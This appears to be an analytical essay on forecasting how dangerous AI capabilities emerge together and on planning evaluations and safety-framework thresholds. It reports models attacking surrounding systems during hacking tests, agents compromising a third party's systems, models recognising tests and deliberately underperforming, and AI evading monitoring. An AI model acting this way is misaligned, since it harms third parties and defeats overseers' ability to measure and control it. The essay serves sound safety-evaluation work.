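The abilities to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, persuade people and do AI research autonomously may be by-products of general progress. If so, when they emerge depends mainly on how difficult they are, and forecasting them doesn't require a detailed table of skills. If they need particular data or training, their timing also depends on each developer's choices.

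Models that are better overall tend to be more dangerous. As with ordinary benchmarks, though, this could be because developers work on many abilities at once. The most informative cases are those where a developer improved a model overall but left out the training or knowledge behind one capability.

### Hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice tests

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared the general ability of 26 chat models with their hazardous knowledge. It measured general ability by the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 71% of the variance. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

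| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(Ren and colleagues print these as negative numbers because their scores reward ignorance.)

These correlations are about what one would expect for any academic subject. If one component accounts for 71% of the variance in a set of benchmarks, a typical benchmark correlates with that component at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. Models seem to acquire hazardous knowledge much as they acquire knowledge of medicine.

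Some of the correlation may come from skill at taking tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%. The 26 models also ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B. Correlations are usually lower among models of similar strength, and those are the models a forecaster most needs to tell apart.

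The results don't show that the hazards are linked to each other except through general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.75 between biology and cybersecurity knowledge, which is the product of their separate correlations with it. Only a clearly higher correlation would suggest another link.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, did not rise with general ability. The correlations between the two were between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models, which also knew more hazardous facts, were if anything slightly easier to trick.

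### The Mythos models

WMDP tests models' knowledge. Newer evidence about what they can do comes mainly from cybersecurity, especially from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the earlier Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of them) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

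Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company didn't explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic also reports a large improvement over Opus 4.6 on many general benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers a different explanation. Its author suspects that Mythos was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, which suit it very well. The author has no inside evidence, and the suspicion contradicts Anthropic's account, though outsiders can't check that account either.

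Anthropic's later models provide a better test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general benchmarks and ahead on some. Anthropic tested all three models with their safeguards turned off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
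|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding flaws in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox, at least a partial exploit | 69% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Firefox, complete exploit | 9% | 52% | 88% | 55% |
| simulated multi-stage attacks | 24% | 34% | 47% | 41% |

The rate of complete Firefox exploits rose from 9% with the earlier Opus model to 52% with the later one, though neither was trained on cyber tasks. This is probably the best evidence that a dangerous capability can emerge as a by-product of other training. The later model may have learned much of what it needed from ordinary practice at reading and debugging code, but the capability would still be a by-product of that practice.

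General ability doesn't seem to explain everything, though. When the models achieved at least a partial Firefox exploit, Opus 4.8 completed it 13% of the time, Opus 5 60% and Mythos 5 98%. Two models with similar general scores therefore differed greatly in their ability to finish an exploit, even though they were almost equally good at finding flaws.

Either extra cyber training or larger size could explain this difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that Fable 5 may be a larger model. The difference has lasted beyond one release, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

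The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found less of a difference when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, judging it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early version completed an attack on one simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. The networks were small and had no active defenders, so success may have depended more on persistence and planning than on advanced exploits. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a model needs special training to carry out a whole attack.

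General ability can also rise without a matching rise in cyber ability, as it did in an earlier model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it tried to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training the model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar on cyber. If the reduction worked, it may not have lasted long, given how much Opus 5 improved three months later without any training on cyber tasks.

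Other companies' models could help separate the two explanations. In its review of the public evidence on Mythos, Epoch AI notes sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But similar results would fit either explanation, since both companies may have trained their models on security problems.

### Biology, AI research and persuasion

Cyber ability has clearly risen alongside general ability. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI recalled that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. To see whether other dangerous capabilities rose at the same time, it helps to compare them within one model. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 covers all four:

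| Capability | Compared with Mythos 5 | What the assessment suggests |
|---|---|---|
| cyberattack | similar at finding flaws, weaker at exploiting them | able to attack small, weakly secured networks once inside |
| biology | similar on automated tests, weaker overall | may help people with basic training to make known weapons, but can't replace the rare experts needed for new ones |
| AI research | comparable | not close to replacing the company's researchers |
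| influence campaigns | – | well below what an autonomous campaign would require |

The apparent unevenness in the last column doesn't show that the four depend on different abilities. Replacing a research team is much harder than attacking a weakly secured network, so even if both depended on a single general ability, models would manage the attack first. The comparison with Mythos 5 is more informative, because a gap in exploiting software flaws but not in AI research suggests that at least these two don't depend on exactly the same abilities.

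Skill at AI research should rise closely with general ability, since much of the work is coding and mathematics. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. This may be partly because the research also involves open-ended work, such as choosing research questions.

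The evidence on persuasion is much weaker. Anthropic tested whether a version of Opus 5 without safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself. This takes planning and organisation as well as persuasive writing, so a model could fail the test and still be very good at changing one person's mind. Persuasion may also depend less on the general factor, because a program can't easily check whether a listener has changed their mind, and a more accurate argument isn't always more convincing.

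### Removing the knowledge and keeping the skill

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers can remove hazardous knowledge from a model without damaging its general ability. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed all documents containing listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that contained the terms.

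The two filtered models and an unfiltered one were each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored at about chance level on WMDP's biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly differed from the unfiltered model's. After 10,000 further steps of training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, they still hadn't reached the unfiltered model's level of knowledge.

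This is strong evidence that a correlation like the one Ren and colleagues found depends on developers' choices. Hazardous knowledge rises with general ability when everyone trains on roughly the same internet text. If some developers filter that text and others don't, the correlation should weaken. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies have mentioned filtering their data but haven't given precise details, so forecasters can't look up which models to treat separately.

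But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that experts could answer from memory and other people could answer only after reading a short passage. The filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt. A filtered model with a web search tool might regain much of the capability if the information was public and easy to find.

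Cyber ability would probably be much harder to filter out. A developer could remove articles about known attacks, but finding a flaw in a program, like fixing one, largely requires understanding what the program does. Removing that skill would make the model worse at programming. Filtering has also been tested only on models that are small by current standards, with questions about factual knowledge, so the results don't show whether a much stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

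### From test scores to the laboratory

A model that scores high on a hazard benchmark may not give anyone a dangerous capability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading mid-2025 models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. By then, such models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks.

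Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily produce. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. So few people finished that it probably would not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although not in completing the whole sequence.

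AI seemed to help people grow cells, which is careful manual work, so the results don't quite fit the idea that AI can't replace practical skill. People had more trouble with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because the models often got these wrong. At least some of the trouble came from skills the models lacked, which newer models may have gained since.

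The trial shows that a capability's emergence on a benchmark can differ greatly from its emergence in real-world use, so a forecast should state which one it predicts. It should also treat the user as part of the system, since a task can require something that neither the user nor the model can do.

### Skill, knowledge and training priorities

Dangerous capabilities can emerge together for at least three reasons, and these have different consequences for a forecaster.

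| What links the capabilities | How a developer could separate them | Will other companies' models show the same link? |
|---|---|---|
| a shared skill | with difficulty, because useful abilities need the skill too | probably |
| shared knowledge | by filtering the training data | if they train on similar data |
| training priorities | by not training for one of them | if they have similar priorities |

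Finding software flaws and fixing them seem to require some of the same skill, because models improved at both even though their developer avoided cyber training. WMDP's biology questions mostly require the same knowledge, which is why filtering out that knowledge worked. The ability to finish an exploit might depend partly on the developer's training priorities, if Mythos 5 had training that Opus 5 lacked.

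Experiments can help identify what links a dangerous capability to general ability. If a model gains the capability once it has the right documents, it was missing knowledge. If it still fails with them, it probably lacks a skill. If a capability improves in one company's models but not in another's of similar general ability, differences in the companies' data or training are a likely cause.

A capability bundle can involve all three. Suppose two biological tasks each need careful planning, which models gain gradually, and specialised knowledge that developers have filtered out. A forecaster using a skill table based on the filtered models would see planning listed as the common skill and might conclude that the tasks are several releases away. But if someone connects the model to specialist papers, it could become able to do both tasks on the same day, without new training.

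### Would strong correlations give more warning?

Some people expect "warning shots", smaller incidents that alarm governments before anything catastrophic happens. This seems to assume that AI has something like an IQ, so that danger rises steadily and the less harmful capabilities come first. Critics reply that AI capabilities have often arrived in an unexpected order. For example, models could write fluent essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word. If the order is unpredictable, the first dangerous capability to appear might be a major one.

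A good counterargument is that a strong general factor should make people less confident that they will get a warning. If dangerous skills are highly correlated, a model that has one will probably have the others, so nobody would see the first one on its own. This matters most for sets of skills that are catastrophic only when a model has all of them.

Correlation can lengthen or shorten the warning, depending on how far apart the capabilities are in difficulty. Suppose the arrival dates of a smaller danger and a larger one each have a standard deviation of 12 months. The table shows the chance that the smaller danger arrives at least six months before the larger one.

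| Gap between the central dates | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36% | 21% | 6% |
| 12 months | 64% | 79% | 94% |

Correlation between a smaller danger and a larger one removes most of the chance of a useful warning if the two are equally difficult, but makes the warning more dependable if the larger danger is clearly harder. The critics of warning shots are right about capabilities of similar difficulty, although a strong general factor doesn't by itself shorten the gap between an easy capability and a hard one.

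Correlation also determines how much people can learn from the smaller danger about when the larger one will come. If the dates are independent, they learn nothing, even if the smaller danger comes first. With a correlation of 0.8, seeing the smaller danger arrive reduces the uncertainty about the larger one's date from 12 months to about 7, and with a correlation of 0.95, to about 4.

The Mythos case shows how short a warning can be. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. By early April, it had announced Mythos, which could do both. A forecaster who expected skill at exploiting flaws to follow skill at finding them would have been right, but one who started to worry only in March would have had about a month to prepare. Earlier models could already find some flaws, so a more attentive observer might have had longer.

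The time between two dangerous capabilities depends as much on the pace of progress as on their correlation. If a single general ability drives both, doubling the speed at which it rises halves the time between them. Autonomous AI research differs from the other three capabilities because it could speed up progress. If it arrives first, the other three could arrive closer together.

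## Planning tests for combinations of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can't test every combination of dangerous capabilities on every new model. Forecasting which capabilities will emerge together can help them choose which combinations to test, by showing which ones are missing only a single skill. They need to plan these tests before the model exists, because capabilities of similar difficulty can emerge together, leaving no time between them to design tests.

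### From a harmful outcome to a task worth watching

The plan starts from a harmful outcome and lists every set of capabilities that would be enough to cause it. This invented example has three such sets, or routes. Existing models already have capabilities P and Q.

| Route | Capabilities needed | Capability still missing | Skills missing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | P, Q, R | R | 4 |
| Y | P, S | S | 4 |
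| Z | Q, T | T | 4 and 5 |

The skill table shows that skill 4 is the missing skill for both R and S. If DINA's "and" rule holds, routes X and Y will become possible together when a model gains that skill. Route Z also needs skill 5, so it may become possible later. Someone who looked only at capabilities would miss these connections, because each route lacks a different capability.

If the forecast gives skill 4 a 10% chance of arriving in the next model, the chance that at least one route opens is also 10%, because all three routes need that skill. If R and S instead had separate, independent 10% chances, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of X and Y opens, but only a 1% chance that both do. A shared missing skill therefore makes it less likely that any route opens but more likely that several open at once. Shared skills also affect the choice of safeguards, because blocking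 P would close both X and Y, while blocking R would close only X.

Evaluators then look for a harmless indicator task that needs skill 4 but no other skill the models lack. If skill 4 were revising a long plan when steps fail, the task might be organising a conference whose speakers keep cancelling. Such tasks are easy to share with outside testers and safer to run than direct tests of the dangerous capability. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems.

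Designing an indicator that appears before R and S is harder. Models become able to do a task that needs exactly skill 4 at the same time as R and S, so the task gives no advance warning of them. Evaluators can still get warning before release by running the task on checkpoints. For earlier warning, they could use easier items that need less of the skill, or give partial credit, but then more models that lack R and S would pass.

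### What a pass means

Suppose the forecast gives a 10% probability that a new model has R. Models with R pass the indicator task 80% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have R and 80 of those would pass. Another 180 would pass without having R. The probability that a model that passes has R is therefore

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9}=\frac{0.08}{0.26}\approx 0.31$$

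The same result means different things depending on the forecast:

| Probability before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 63% | 10% |

A 31% probability that the model has R justifies wider testing. Evaluators should test R directly, with good tools and many attempts, and also test S, because it depends on the same skill. But the 31% figure doesn't justify concluding that the model is dangerous. More than two-thirds of the models that pass lack R, and route X also requires P and Q. If evaluators are 90% sure that the model has P and 90% sure that it has Q, the probability that it has all three is between 11% and 31%, depending on how the three are related. Even a model with all three might fail to combine them.

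A pass on a second indicator task would raise the probability to 64% if that task had the same pass rates and independent errors. But any strong model may do better on both tasks. Suppose that, among models that passed the first task, 90% of those with R and 60% of those without it also pass the second. The probability then rises only to 40%. Evaluators can check for this with a control task that is equally hard but doesn't need skill 4. If the new model improves as much on the control, general progress probably explains the pass.

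The responses should be fixed before anyone sees the results, because people can usually find a way to explain away an inconvenient pass, especially a few days before a release. For this example, they might be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| the model fails the indicator task | repeat it at the next checkpoint and after any change of tools |
| the model passes it | test R and S directly, and add no new tools or users until then |
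| testers find R or S, or can't rule them out | strengthen safeguards and test the whole route in isolation |
| the whole route works | treat the danger threshold as crossed |

### How safety frameworks treat combinations

Early work on dangerous capabilities considered combinations. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, persuasion, long-term planning and acquiring weapons. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities together would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful goals. They also noted that people or other AI systems could supply some of the capabilities.

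Companies have since mostly set thresholds one domain at a time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and describes thresholds as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk. A threshold in one domain can still involve a combination of capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in biology is to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat, using laboratory equipment without human help. That takes planning and control of tools as well as knowledge of biology.

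OpenAI also recognises one combination that crosses domains. A model that can hack well and act for long periods without direction might get around monitoring and other restrictions, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. So a "High" result in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal use. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category with this effect. For models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a broader potential rule, which would require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category.

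The cyber rule has had a serious test. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's use as an agent for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, more than three weeks later. A cyber result that was still uncertain had therefore led to tests and safeguards for misalignment.

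The threshold for misaligned AI, one of four in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explicitly combines several conditions. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have moderate capacity for both autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how people use the model, so an existing model could cross the threshold when a company gives it more access.

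The remaining threshold concerns automated research, for now mainly AI research. Anthropic warns that automating research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. It therefore recommends that a developer at this level demonstrate strong protections against misuse by outsiders and insiders and against misaligned models, though it doesn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November because of what it expected from future models. A document from the previous day described Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, as probably still below the threshold. A forecast can therefore already trigger a company's response, although this one concerned the general pace of progress and not a particular bundle of capabilities.

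An older version of Anthropic's policy came closer to using an indicator task. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but wouldn't automatically require those safeguards. The current list of thresholds doesn't include this checkpoint.

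Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has two levels, critical and tracked. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article about the April 2026 update, explains that reaching a tracked level leads to a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes critical. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses both levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and treats cybersecurity separately. A rule about testing other domains would fit naturally at a tracked level.

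The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also divides risks by type. METR (2025) bases its template for company frameworks mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. Companies using the August 2025 version assess cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, then look for any additional systemic risks. A company could list a combination of capabilities as an additional risk, but only if someone there thought of it.

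OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the code, combines abilities within its loss-of-control category. The middle tier describes a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection. It is unclear how to classify a model that can do only one of these. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

A model just below the threshold in several domains at once wouldn't necessarily trigger any of these rules. OpenAI's final decisions draw on all the available evidence and Anthropic publishes an overall assessment of risk, so experts might still notice the danger, but for most combinations they would do so only if someone chose to look for it.

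### Where the plan can go wrong

A route to harm may depend on a capability that nobody measures. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Yet the framework's description of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, so persuasion can matter in combination with other capabilities even if it isn't severe enough alone. OpenAI's newer framework covers harmful manipulation but favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

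A harmless test of the complete task is worth including even when the tests of individual capabilities look thorough. If a model passes the test for every listed capability but fails the complete task, the list is probably missing something, such as the ability to combine steps, which He and colleagues found lacking in models trained on single operations. If the model completes the task without a capability thought to be necessary, there is probably another way to do it.

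Tools and people can also supply what the model lacks. For example, a search tool might find information that was filtered out of the model's training data. Evaluators can test the model alone, with each tool, and with a person who has one of the missing skills. A large jump in success shows which addition matters. OpenAI already treats some changes to an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it, as possible reasons for a new assessment.

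Weak elicitation, meaning that testers don't bring out everything a model can do, mainly makes a failed test less reassuring. Suppose it halves both pass rates in the example, to 40% for models with R and 10% for models without it. A pass still raises the probability that a model has R to 31%, but a fail now leaves it at 6.9% instead of 2.7%. Testers should suspect weak elicitation if scores keep rising as they add attempts, better prompts or better scaffolds. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations by late 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

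A model might also recognise a test and underperform. If this lowers the pass rate for models with R from 80% to 40%, while models without R still pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 18% and a fail leaves it at 7.7%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger covert capabilities.

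A skill model could help detect underperformance, because it predicts how well an AI should do on dangerous items from its results on harmless ones. If the AI solves hard harmless items but fails easier dangerous ones that need the same skills, it may be deliberately underperforming. But it may also be refusing to help, or its developer may have filtered out the relevant knowledge. Testers can check for these causes by using a version that doesn't refuse and putting the missing facts in the prompt. If they still suspect underperformance, OpenAI proposes assuming a conservative upper bound on the AI's ability.

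Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that recognised the trap would also have made no attempts.

Weak elicitation, or a model's recognition that it is being tested, can affect every test in a bundle at once. If three tests each miss a capability 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it together less than 1% of the time. If the misses have a single cause, all three could miss it together 20% of the time. Several negative results may therefore be only slightly more reassuring than one.

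### False alarms and missed bundles

Suppose evaluators have 100 possible bundles to check. Each is missing one capability, which a new model has a 10% chance of having. Error-free direct tests for all 100 missing capabilities would find about ten. If evaluators tested only where the model passed an indicator task, they would run about 26 direct tests and find about eight. The other 74 tests would find the remaining two, or one for every 37 tests.

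Skipping those tests therefore makes sense only if missing a capability would be less bad than having to run 37 direct tests. It would be far worse if the missed capability could complete a bundle capable of killing thousands of people. In such cases, evaluators should use indicator tasks to decide what to test first, and skip direct tests only if they run out of time or staff.

Stronger responses need stronger evidence because they make false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, prompted by the hacking incident and by early evidence about Astra. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It also warns that its checks may slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work on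 defending against cyberattacks.

If a company gives ten indicator tasks to a model that has none of the capabilities they are meant to detect, and the model has a 20% chance of passing each one anyway, it will pass at least one 89% of the time (assuming independent errors). A rule that stopped training after any pass would stop most such models, and the company would probably soon abandon it. The company could keep a rule that any pass leads to a few days of further testing, even with that many false alarms.

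Showing that a model is below a threshold has also become harder. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This approach seems sensible for precautions that take little effort compared with the harm that could result from missing a combination of dangerous capabilities.

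The harm from a missed bundle also depends on whether the developer can still respond. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model when someone discovers the problem, although some harm may already have happened. The developer can't recall copies of a model once it has published the parameters. The 2.7% probability that remains after a model fails the indicator task might therefore be acceptable for a limited trial but too high for publishing the parameters.
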